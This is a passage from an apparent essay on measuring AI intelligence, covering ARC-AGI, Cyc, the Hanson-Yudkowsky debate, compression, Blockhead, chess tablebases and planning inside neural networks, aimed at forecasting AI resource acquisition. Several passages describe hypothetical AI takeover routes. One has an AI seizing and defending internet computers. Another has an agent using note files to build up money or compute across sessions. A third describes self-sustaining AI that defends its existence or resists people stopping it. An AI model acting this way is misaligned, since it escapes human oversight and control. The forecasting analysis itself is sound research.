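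These results are strong evidence that AI agents can now work out unfamiliar games without instructions. They are less informative about skill-acquisition efficiency as Chollet defines it, because an ARC score isn't adjusted for the knowledge and practice a model brings to the test. Frieder's system uses a language model with 176 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. The large system has far more skill, but we would need to know everything each had learned from to decide which is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task as a measure of efficiency, but this is closer to Yudkowsky's kind of efficiency than Chollet's.

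The Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones. The third version's unstated goals are more relevant to predicting whether an agent will acquire resources. ARC Prize says its games reward "the ability to set your own goals when the objective isn't clear". But the designers have already decided what counts as winning, and the agent only has to discover it. An agent that is good at this could take up a new goal without being told what it is, but its score doesn't predict what it would do after winning.

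## Measuring intelligence by what a system knows

Chollet's measure gives a system no credit for the knowledge it starts with. Some researchers take nearly the opposite view, that intelligence consists mainly of knowledge. A doctor who recognises a rare disease within a minute relies mostly on what she already knows, and a much cleverer person without medical training could study the same patient all day and miss it.

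### Knowledge and data

Henmon's 1921 definition counts a person's knowledge as part of their intelligence. Legg and Hutter suggest that this may reflect a time before computers with vast memories, when nobody had to ask whether a machine full of facts was intelligent. Their question about the library and the internet is partly about what counts as knowledge. Modern accounts count information as knowledge only if it has a context that gives it meaning, but Legg and Hutter find this hard to make precise. They propose that information is merely data unless someone can use it effectively for a number of purposes.

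This leaves open who uses the knowledge. A medical library has thousands of uses for a doctor, but it can't treat anyone by itself. The ability to treat patients belongs to the doctor and the library together. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, knowledge counts towards intelligence indirectly, because an agent may need to know a great deal to do well in some environments.

A store, such as a library, holds information and returns it on request without selecting among outcomes. A store with the plans of every bank vault in a city would never rob a bank, but it would make a burglar more capable. So someone assessing an AI agent should find out what the agent can look up as well as what it already knows.

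### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished two kinds of intelligence. Fluid intelligence is a general, flexible and largely innate ability to deal with new problems. Crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person acquires over time. A teenager may have about as much fluid intelligence as an adult but usually has less crystallised intelligence, because they have had less time to learn. Legg and Hutter note that it is hard to determine how much each kind influences the other.

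They ask whether a young child, who learns quickly but makes mistakes any adult would avoid, is as intelligent as an adult. In their view, the answer depends on how soon the agent has to succeed. An agent that succeeds immediately may only be experienced, and one that succeeds eventually may only be willing to try vast numbers of solutions. They therefore associate intelligence with adapting as quickly as the problem allows.

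Most standard intelligence tests are static, meaning they test a person's knowledge and ability to solve one-off problems. This usually works, since people who learn well tend to know more, but it underrates a good learner who has had little schooling. In a dynamic test, the tester acts as a teacher, setting a series of problems and giving feedback after each attempt.

Suppose one woman scores 60 on a vocabulary test and another scores 40. Both then spend an hour learning twenty words of an unfamiliar language, with corrections as they go. The first remembers 9 and the second 17. The first woman did better on the static test of vocabulary, but the second did better on the dynamic test of learning. Dynamic tests cost more and give the tester more chances to influence the result, and they were not yet well established when Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007. Legg and Hutter pointed out that a computer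 can do the tester's job when the subject is a machine.

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, is close to a dynamic test. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and recorded the median number of actions that successful players needed on each level. With software that preserved its earlier reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The games require only very basic knowledge, so this is good evidence that the system has something like fluid intelligence, and it also holds far more facts than any person does. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize cautions that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

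### The knowledge principle and Cyc

The AI researcher Douglas Lenat worked on search before turning to stored knowledge. In the 1970s he wrote a program that followed rules of thumb to look for interesting mathematical ideas. Its successor, EURISKO, could also revise its own rules, and it designed the fleets Lenat used to win a national war-game tournament in 1981. Both programs made promising discoveries at first and then stalled. Lenat concluded that they needed a large stock of common-sense knowledge.

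He and Edward Feigenbaum made the general case in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, a 1987 conference paper that was published in a longer version in 1991. Their "knowledge principle" is that a program can do a complicated job well only if it knows a lot about the world it works in. The best evidence for this at the time came from expert systems, programs that applied rules supplied by human specialists. In a test at Stanford, one such program, MYCIN, recommended antibiotics about as well as specialists did. Its method of reasoning was simple, and most of its skill came from several hundred medical rules.

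But expert systems failed badly outside their subject. Lenat and Feigenbaum joked that a medical program, asked about a rusty old car, might diagnose measles. Their "breadth hypothesis" is that to cope with unexpected situations, a program must also be able to fall back on increasingly general knowledge and draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. For example, a program that knew nothing about leaking fuel tanks could use general facts about liquids, or compare the leak to a bleeding wound and try pressing something against it. Both abilities require a program to know about far more than its own subject.

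Lenat and Feigenbaum also held that researchers should test such ideas by experiment on large problems. They expected a program's intelligence to change qualitatively once the program crossed certain thresholds. The experiment was Cyc, which Lenat had started in Texas in 1984. His staff wrote down common sense by hand in a formal logical language, including facts so obvious that no encyclopedia mentions them, such as that people who die stay dead. Once Cyc held enough knowledge, it was supposed to learn the rest by reading, and eventually to make discoveries. Lenat hoped that reading would take over from hand-coding after about a decade.

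By the time Lenat died in 2023, the Cyc project had taken roughly 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million, and Cyc held tens of millions of facts and rules. Some businesses and government agencies found uses for it, but people still had to supply most of its knowledge.

This failure is stronger evidence against entering knowledge by hand than against the knowledge principle. Language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, store an enormous amount of knowledge, which contributes to nearly everything they do well. Lenat believed that a program needs a lot of knowledge before it can learn much by reading, but a language model starts with random numbers and learns by predicting the next word in trillions of words of text.

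### Accumulated content or a better process

Hanson admired Lenat's Cyc project and accepted Lenat's conclusion that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and that researchers overrate clever designs. He defended this view in blog posts in late 2008, while debating with Yudkowsky whether an AI could improve itself very rapidly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects these posts.

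Yudkowsky replied that Cyc knew almost nothing about the real world. He suggested replacing every English word in a program with a meaningless label and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play just as well, because its moves don't depend on what the programmers call a bishop. In Cyc, a statement that cats are animals might become "G41 are G07", from which nobody could learn anything about cats. Yudkowsky concluded that most of the apparent knowledge was in the minds of the people reading the labels.

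The test is useful for catching programmers who mistake their own knowledge for the program's. It may be a little too strict for Cyc, since a large enough set of relations between labels would start to narrow down what the labels could refer to. Language models do well on a version of the test because they receive text as arbitrary code numbers, and shuffling those numbers before training would make no real difference to what they learn.

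The wider debate was about whether progress comes mainly from accumulating content or from improving the process that produces it. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool whose tools help improve one another. The company keeps its improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew of was the team led by computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, which showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team planned to use its tools to build better tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that the team would have done much better if it had been able to visit the future and see modern software. He thought most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

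Yudkowsky distinguished the structure that does the optimising from whatever it optimises. Natural selection works through mutation, inheritance and differences in survival. This structure has changed little in billions of years, while its products have gone from single cells to tigers. Similarly, human brains have changed little since people were hunter-gatherers, but their products now include mathematics and power stations. Products can accelerate further progress, as writing did, even if the structure stays the same. An AI that could rewrite its own program would be different, because its product would be a better optimiser.

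This is how Yudkowsky explained Engelbart's failure. The mouse let programmers point faster, but it didn't improve their brains, which did most of the work. If better tools speed up a fifth of a project tenfold and leave the rest unchanged, the whole project takes 82% of the original time, so the team is only about 1.2 times as fast. If the improvement also reached the other four-fifths, the gain could be far larger. Yudkowsky used the word "recursivity" for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a new resource or a change in its own design.

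Hanson and Yudkowsky could both be right, since accumulated content can explain most of human progress even if a self-improving AI would progress differently. Their distinction between content and process is also imprecise. Algebra is content that a student learns from a book, but it improves how she solves problems afterwards. A language model stores facts and methods in the same set of numbers, so nobody can neatly separate its knowledge from its reasoning.

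The debate bears on resource acquisition because agents compete differently for knowledge than for hardware. Yudkowsky noted that several competitors can use a good design at once, unless patents prevent it, whereas an AI that took over poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs. Hanson likewise listed cases in which a resource costs much less to seize and defend than it is worth, which favours whoever gets there first. If progress comes mostly from content, an ambitious AI would gain a lot from reading, copying and trading with others. If progress depends more on a better process, the AI would have a stronger reason to secure computing power for itself. Both forecasts assume that the AI wants to improve, which cannot be inferred from how much it knows.

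### What isolated groups lose

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their dominance less to individual cleverness than to knowledge built up over generations. One of his examples is the Polar Inuit, an isolated group in north-west Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older members, who knew the most. The survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows or the right kind of fish spear, or build the long entrance tunnels that kept snow houses warm. They regained these skills about forty years later, when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them.

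The survivors had the same kind of brains as their parents and strong reasons to solve the problem. The caribou and fish were still there, but the survivors could not get them without bows and spears. An agent's knowledge therefore partly determines what it can use as a resource.

People can also follow useful knowledge without understanding it. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains compounds that release cyanide. In the Colombian Amazon, Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but it leaves some poison that can do harm over many years. A clever cook who tried a shorter recipe would probably see nothing wrong, so the inherited recipe protects people better than their own reasoning would.

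These cases support Hanson's point about small insights, but Yudkowsky's side can answer that chimpanzees also live in groups and learn from one another, yet accumulate very little. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but were much better at learning from others. So humans may have started with a better process for acquiring content, and then gained most of their ability from the content itself.

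### Compression as a measure of knowledge

People can measure how well a mind predicts, though they can't simply count the facts in it. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, showed in 1948 that prediction and compression are closely related. A good code gives likely events shorter descriptions than unlikely ones, ideally using −log₂ p bits for an event with probability p.

Suppose a weather station reports sun, cloud, rain or snow each day. Someone who knows nothing about the local climate gives each a probability of 1/4, so every report takes 2 bits. In fact half of the days are sunny, a quarter are cloudy, an eighth are rainy and an eighth are snowy. Someone who knows this can use a better code:

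| Weather | Probability | Code | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cloud | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| Rain | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| Snow | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

The average is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3, or 1.75 bits a day. Over 1,000 days, knowing the climate saves 250 bits. Someone who falsely believed that snow fell on half of the days and rain on a quarter, and who used the shortest codes for those, would need about 2.6 bits a day, more than someone who knew nothing about the climate.

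The same method works for text. After the words "the capital of France is", a predictor that gives "Paris" a probability of 99% needs about 0.01 bits to encode it. A predictor that assigns equal probability to a thousand cities needs about 10 bits. Knowledge of geography, grammar or chemistry can therefore help a compressor save space when the text depends on it.

Since 2006, Hutter has offered prizes for compressing text from Wikipedia. The current task is to compress a billion bytes, roughly a billion letters, and the prize fund is €500,000. An entry's size includes the program that restores the text, so nobody can win by storing the text inside the program. In 2024, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll reduced the total to just under 111 million bytes, about a ninth of the original.

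Large language models compress text better than this, but they are far too big to win. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues tested one with 70 billion adjustable numbers. Although it was trained mainly on text, it compressed small pieces of photographs to 43% of their original size, better than the common image format PNG, and samples of recorded speech to 16%, better than the audio format FLAC. These figures leave out the size of the model, which was much larger than the files. Including it makes sense when measuring how efficiently a system stores one encyclopedia, but makes less sense when the same system will handle millions of other texts.

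In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang and colleagues tested about thirty language models on twelve standard tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics, and measured how well each model compressed recently collected text that it was unlikely to have memorised. Models that needed fewer bits per character to compress the text had higher average test scores, and the relationship was close to a straight line, with a correlation of about −0.95. This strongly supports using compression to compare models trained only to predict text. The relationship may not hold for today's products, because later training in step-by-step problem solving can raise test scores without improving the prediction of ordinary text.

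Compression also measures memory for details that most people wouldn't associate with intelligence. A program must reproduce every date, web link and spelling mistake to restore Wikipedia exactly, so a brilliant reader who remembered only the ideas would do badly.

Compression also doesn't measure how a system chooses actions. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, uses its predictions to choose actions, but a compressor only predicts. A compressor that had learned from a bank's records might predict most of the bank's transfers, but nothing in its task would lead it to make one.

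### Language models as stores of knowledge and programs

In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes a language model as "a medium for storing knowledge and programs". Training fits an enormous curve to text, and in ordinary use the curve stays fixed afterwards, like a database that nobody updates. A prompt works as an address in this database. If a user asks how to sort a list and wants the answer in the style of a pirate, the model retrieves a fact about sorting and a small program for changing the style of a text.

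Unlike a library, this kind of database can return items that nobody put into it, because the model can blend what it has stored. But Chollet thinks that blending works only near familiar examples. For a few months after its release in 2022, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same. A trick question in which both weigh one kilo is common on the internet, and the model repeated the usual answer regardless of the numbers.

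Chollet's main evidence is the first version of his ARC puzzles. He estimates that developers scaled up language models about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, but without extra methods the models' scores on these puzzles rose only from 0% to around 10%. Scores rose much further when developers let systems search through possible solutions, or adjust their own settings, during the test. OpenAI's o3 reached 76% in December 2024, at about $200 a puzzle, and Chollet accepted that o3 showed signs of genuine fluid intelligence.

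His description therefore fits a model that answers immediately better than one that spends an hour working on a problem. AI systems' later results on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 also make it partly out of date as an account of what they can do. But it still distinguishes retrieving an answer from working it out, which a test of knowledge can't do by itself.

### Scoring knowledge, storage and retrieval separately

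Asking how much a system knows seems to combine several questions: how much it has stored, whether it can add more, and whether it can retrieve what it has. A library holds knowledge but needs librarians to add more. A person with amnesia may remember their childhood but not this morning. Someone else may know a name but be unable to recall it. Some recent tests separate these questions.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which developed partly from Cattell's distinction and draws on a century of statistical studies of human test results. The paper divides intelligence into ten abilities worth 10% each. It specifies tasks and gives examples for each ability,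 and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available.

| Ability (each worth 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
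| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The knowledge tasks ask about subjects such as physics, history and everyday common sense. The storage tasks test whether a system remembers new experiences, such as the plot of a film the user showed it last weekend. The retrieval tasks test how fluently a system produces what it knows and whether it avoids inventing things. One question asks for Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, and the right response is that he never fought one. Both models earned 4 of the 6 points for fluency and none of the 4 points for avoiding inventions. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% of questions in one test of obscure facts, while Anthropic's models invented answers much less often.

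GPT-5 scored nearly full marks for knowledge and zero for storing more of it. Henmon's definition would group the two together, although he mentioned the capacity for knowledge as well as its possession.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead. A system could score 90% and still be severely impaired because it remembered nothing from one day to the next. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits poorly with adding up ten scores. They also chose to weight the ten abilities equally. If storage counted for 20% and the other nine shared the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to about 51%.

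Hendrycks and colleagues use "capability contortions" to mean using a model's strengths to cover up its weaknesses. For instance, developers often make up for poor long-term storage by giving a model very long inputs, such as all the code in a project. This is expensive, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to fail on tasks where weeks of material build up. Developers also let models search for facts the models can't reliably recall. Search helps with facts in a database, but it does not replace a memory that grows with experience.

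The scores are now more than a year old, and in August 2026 the project's website, where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. After Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president suggested that GPT-6 Astra was AGI or close to it, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (September 2026) pointed out that no test for AGI is generally accepted and that Astra had not been tested on some proposed components of general intelligence. Khoja and Hiscott had thought that storage was the most uncertain gap and that closing it would take a moderate breakthrough. Khoja, who worked on the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

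*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence differently, into ten faculties. The framework comes from Google DeepMind, and Legg is a co-author. It defines learning as acquiring knowledge, and memory as keeping and retrieving it over time. A system that can recall old facts but can't update them fails at learning, while one that has lost by Friday what it learned on Monday fails at memory. Memory also includes discarding outdated information and remembering to do something later, such as buying milk. The framework compares a system with a broad sample of adults on each faculty, without combining the results into one total.

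The two groups also treat tools differently. Hendrycks and colleagues think search tools hide a weakness. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. But they accept that tools can spoil a particular test. If a system may search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They also say that people who take the test for comparison should have the same tools.

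Testing the whole system usually predicts its behaviour better than testing the model alone. An AI that forgets everything between sessions would find it hard to build up money or computing power over several months, unless it kept its accounts and plans in a file and read the file at the start of each session. A low storage score for the model alone is therefore weak reassurance if the model can keep notes. However, people can inspect or delete notes more easily than knowledge inside a network.

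Hendrycks and colleagues do not include resource gathering in their definition of AGI. They use the term "Self-Sustaining AI" for a system that can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence, and they think it could arrive before or after AGI. Burnell and colleagues similarly separate what a system can do from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do, such as its willingness to take risks. An AI with a perfect memory could recall the password to every account it had opened, but its memory score would not help predict whether it would open another.

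## Telling whether an answer was stored or worked out

Suppose a teacher asks two students for 17 × 24, and both answer 408. One multiplied the numbers, while the other had seen the answer sheet. Their matching answers don't show which of them can multiply, but asking for 18 × 24 probably would. The same problem arises with machines. A system that works out its answers may cope with situations nobody prepared it for, such as people trying to stop it, while one that only looks up answers is limited to those already in its store.

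### A machine that looks up every reply

The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes an imaginary machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine's programmers have listed every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that start with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. After the judge's second message, it searches for conversations that start with the three lines so far, and so on.

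The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, one of the programmers must have thought of it. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once, White against one and Black against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so he always wins one game or draws both, and looks like a genius.

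One objection is that no machine's intelligence would be its own, because people program every machine. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would be different. It could give answers its makers had never thought of, and its intelligence would belong to it just as a child's belongs to the child, not the parents.

Legg and Hutter accept that the machine, which philosophers call Blockhead, challenges any test of outward behaviour, including their own measure. They reply that they "simply do not care" whether a successful agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. This is reasonable for someone who only wants to know what a machine can do. A patient, for example, has no reason to prefer a diagnosis the doctor worked out to an equally good one the doctor remembered.

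Others make efficiency part of the concept of intelligence. Yudkowsky's definition would rate Blockhead very low because of the storage it needs. David Dowe and Alan Hájek wanted the Turing test to also require a machine to store its knowledge in compressed form, which would exclude Blockhead. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, said that intelligence must avert "the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search", in which each extra step multiplies the work.

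Block replies that anyone who adds such a condition has conceded his point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also thinks the condition is hard to state. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough to pass the test, a cleverly shortened version of his table might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since human thinking may also become unmanageable on long problems. His first argument seems right, but the second matters less for forecasting, because even a rough idea of how fast a table grows can rule some tables out.

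### The size of the table

A byte has 256 possible values and can hold about one typed character. If a machine receives one byte at each step, a lookup table needs 256 entries for the first step, 65,536 for the second and 256^100, or about 10^241, for the hundredth. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, and a hundred characters make only a sentence or two. For an hour of conversation in which the judge can type up to 500 characters per message, McDermott (2013) estimates in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that the table would need about 10^17,500 entries.

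A program that works out its replies can be tiny compared with a table that stores them. Suppose the task is to report, after each byte, whether the sum of all the bytes so far is odd or even. A table of complete histories still needs about 10^241 entries to cover 100 steps. A program only has to remember whether the previous total was odd, which takes one bit, and the same program works for a million steps.

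Nobody could build Block's machine, but he is attacking a definition, so his counterexample only has to be logically possible. He even imagines creatures the size of electrons recording the conversations in a region of infinitely divisible matter. Forecasters need to consider only machines that could exist, since only those can acquire resources, so they can treat a system's size as strong evidence of whether its answers were stored. If a system that fits in a data centre can converse sensibly for an hour on any subject, it is not reading from a table of complete conversations, because the table would not fit.

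In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that a lookup table of replies for every conversation up to a given length would be finite. Any proof that computers cannot pass the Turing test must therefore consider the resources required. He also describes the view that a compact program could match the table only if it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason, so efficiency would separate a mind from a table. He finds this idea extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it.

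The size argument rules out only a complete table. Block suggests a hybrid of a smaller set of stored conversations and tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. McDermott doubts that any short list of tricks would let a machine pass an hour-long test. He is probably right if the judge asks probing questions, but most systems face easier ones. A customer-service program with stored replies to the thousand most common questions could seem competent for months.

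### The endgame table and the searching program

Chess endgame tables are the closest thing to Blockhead that people have built, because they cover every legal position up to a set number of pieces. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post by revoof on the chess site Lichess, describes the table that Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished in 2018. It covers all 423,836,835,667,331 legal positions with seven pieces, counting the kings, and takes up 18.4 terabytes. Guo spent five months computing it on two machines, one of which could run 384 calculations at once.

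The computer works backwards. It marks every position in which one side is checkmated, then every position from which a player can give checkmate in one move. Next it marks the positions in which every legal move allows the opponent to give checkmate, and so on. When it can mark no more, the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the computer has to build the smaller tables first.

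One program may find a move by searching forwards from the position on the board, while another looks it up. Suppose a position has 20 legal moves and only one of them wins. If the baseline makes all 20 equally likely, finding the winning move scores 4.3 bits for either program. If the two programs always make the same moves, they also earn the same rewards, so Legg and Hutter's formula can't distinguish them either.

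The moves are not always the same in practice. In the longest seven-piece win, the stronger side needs 517 moves to force a winning capture, far too many for a program to search without tables. But such positions are rare in real games. In a test posted in the forum discussion *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, played 50,000 games against a copy of itself that could also consult six-piece tables. The version without tables scored 49.8%, within the margin of error of an even result.

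The two systems differ much more when someone changes the rules. Stalemate, in which the player to move has no legal move but is not in check, is currently a draw. Suppose it became a loss for that player. A programmer could change a few lines of the searching program, and it would follow the new rule from the next move, although its estimates of distant positions would be less reliable until someone adjusted them. Many of the table's entries would be wrong, and because nothing in the table shows which ones, someone would have to rebuild it, starting with the smallest endings.

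A new goal causes similar trouble for stored answers. Guo and de Man's table leads to the quickest winning capture, pawn move or checkmate, because the rules of chess allow a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. Lichess' *Op1*, a partial table for eight pieces, instead leads to the quickest winning capture, promotion or checkmate. Someone who wanted the quickest checkmate would need a third kind of table, whereas a searching program needs only an instruction to prefer shorter mates. Stored answers can still serve more than one goal, since a player who wanted to lose could use any of these tables to find losing moves.

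The table is an optimised object, and the optimisation took place during the five months of computing that produced it. The software that reads the table may compare the entries for a few legal moves, but this is a very small part of the work. McDermott makes a related point about Blockhead. A computer, rather than a team of writers, could in principle produce Blockhead's table by running an intelligent program on every possible input and recording the replies. He concludes that we should credit the table with whatever mental states we would credit to the program.

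That conclusion seems too generous for prediction. Only the program could respond to something outside the recorded cases. But McDermott is right that it matters where the entries came from. If Guo's machines had started a new calculation whenever somebody changed the rules, the machines and the table together would have adapted, though five months late. The same applies to a company that retrains an AI model every week on the tasks the model failed. A forecaster should therefore find out whether the process that produced the stored answers is still running.

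### Four tests

The chess comparison suggests four ways to find out how a system gets its answers:

1. Change the goal or a rule. Choose a change that the stored answers don't already cover, and see whether the system adjusts without anyone retraining or reprogramming it.
2. Vary the thinking time. A search usually finds better answers when it has longer, while a lookup returns the same answer however long it takes.
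3. Test new cases. Use problems that were not available when people built the system, and check how many resemble ones that were.
4. Inspect the mechanism. Look for intermediate steps, such as moves the system is considering, then alter them and see whether its final choice changes.

None of these tests is conclusive alone. A program that already plays perfectly can't improve with more time, so a lack of improvement doesn't show that its answers were stored. A calculator gives correct answers to sums nobody has asked before, but it follows a fixed method and compares no alternatives. Correct answers to new cases can therefore show that a system works out its answers, but not that it searches.

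The new cases also have to be unusual enough. Lichess's partial table covers only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions, but it covers about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach in real games. Someone who tested the table on ordinary games would greatly overestimate its coverage.

### New cases and thinking time in chess networks

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested whether a neural network could play strong chess without searching. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million online games and had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates. Their software plays the legal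 move that the network rates highest, without generating any of the opponent's replies.

The largest network had 270 million parameters and reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move matched the solution. Of the puzzles' starting positions, 1.33% were in its training data. Even if the network had memorised all of those, it must have solved about 94% of the set some other way.

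*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* describes a neater test of the same kind on a different network.

The 2024 paper from the team behind the chess program Leela Chess Zero shows a position in which Black can trap a white rook by advancing a pawn. The network chooses this move when White has a pawn on a certain square. If the researchers remove that pawn, the trap no longer works and the network no longer chooses the move. A system that relied on general resemblance to familiar positions could easily miss such a small change.

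Ruoss and colleagues' network did much worse against other programs than against people, with a rating of 2299. They suggest three possible reasons: people often resign lost games while programs play on, programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable.

The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. It gave a checkmate in three moves and a checkmate in five the same top score, so it could switch between plans without completing either. When its five best moves all scored above 99%, the researchers' software used Stockfish to confirm the scores and then choose among those moves. The games therefore involved some search, but only when the network was already winning easily.

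More thinking time clearly improves programs that can use it. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Leela's network was rated 2418 when it chose moves by evaluating positions without further search, and 2858 when it searched with 400 simulations per move. By the standard rating formula, the version with search should score about 93% against the version without it. Search raised the rating of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, from 1992 to 2470. Ruoss and colleagues' own network can't benefit from extra time, because it does the same amount of calculation for every move.

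These results rule out a table of memorised positions, but they don't show whether the network learned a vast collection of rules of thumb or something more like looking ahead. Among smaller networks of equal size, those with 8 layers solved 79.5% of puzzles, compared with 54.7% for those with 2 layers, and there was little benefit beyond 16 layers. Ruoss and colleagues point out that successive layers could be carrying out successive steps of a search, but extra layers also help with many other calculations.

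### Looking for plans inside a network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the Leela network that proposes moves. The network keeps separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could alter the activity for one square and measure the effect on the chosen move. Altering the activity for squares that pieces would move to later in the best line had unusually large effects. The researchers also found components that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe trained on the network's activity predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions with a single best line.

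This is good evidence that a network can learn to look ahead without anyone programming it to. But Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose positions where looking ahead was likely. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that they used puzzles the network had solved and that are hard to judge without considering future moves. The network may use simpler methods in other positions. Looking ahead along one line of moves is also simpler than searching, which compares several lines.

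Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers more than one line of play and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it does so varies greatly from one position to another.

A network may look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats Jenner and colleagues' analyses on "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network seems to find the solution partway through its calculation but then abandons it. The paper attributes this to learned priors, roughly habits about which moves are usually good, overriding the look-ahead. Finding a planning mechanism is therefore not enough to show that it controls what a system does. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) continues the research on such networks.

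In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues found stronger evidence of planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A careless push can leave a box permanently stuck against a wall, so planning helps. The network had no built-in search procedure or model of the game and learned entirely from rewards.

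Bush and colleagues trained probes to read from the network's activity, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together these directions formed a route for the player and each box. The routes often appeared well before the moves, and the network extended and corrected them as it calculated. It seemed to work forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. When the researchers wrote a different route into the network's activity, the player tended to follow it.

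The network also passed the thinking-time test, solving more levels when given more time to calculate before its first move. This ability appeared at about the same stage of training as the internal plans. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) had found that a similar network sometimes paces in circles before a difficult stretch, which gives it extra time to calculate.

This is about as convincing as such evidence gets, because the behaviour, the internal readings and the interventions all agree. But it concerns a small network in a simple game, where the researchers could guess in advance what a plan would look like. Nobody knows as well what to look for in an AI agent that runs a business. Sokoban also has only one goal, getting the boxes onto the targets, so the experiments don't show whether the network could plan for any other. Arghal and colleagues' language model handled a swapped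 start and goal, but its task was still to reach a square.

### Does agent-like behaviour require an agent-like structure?

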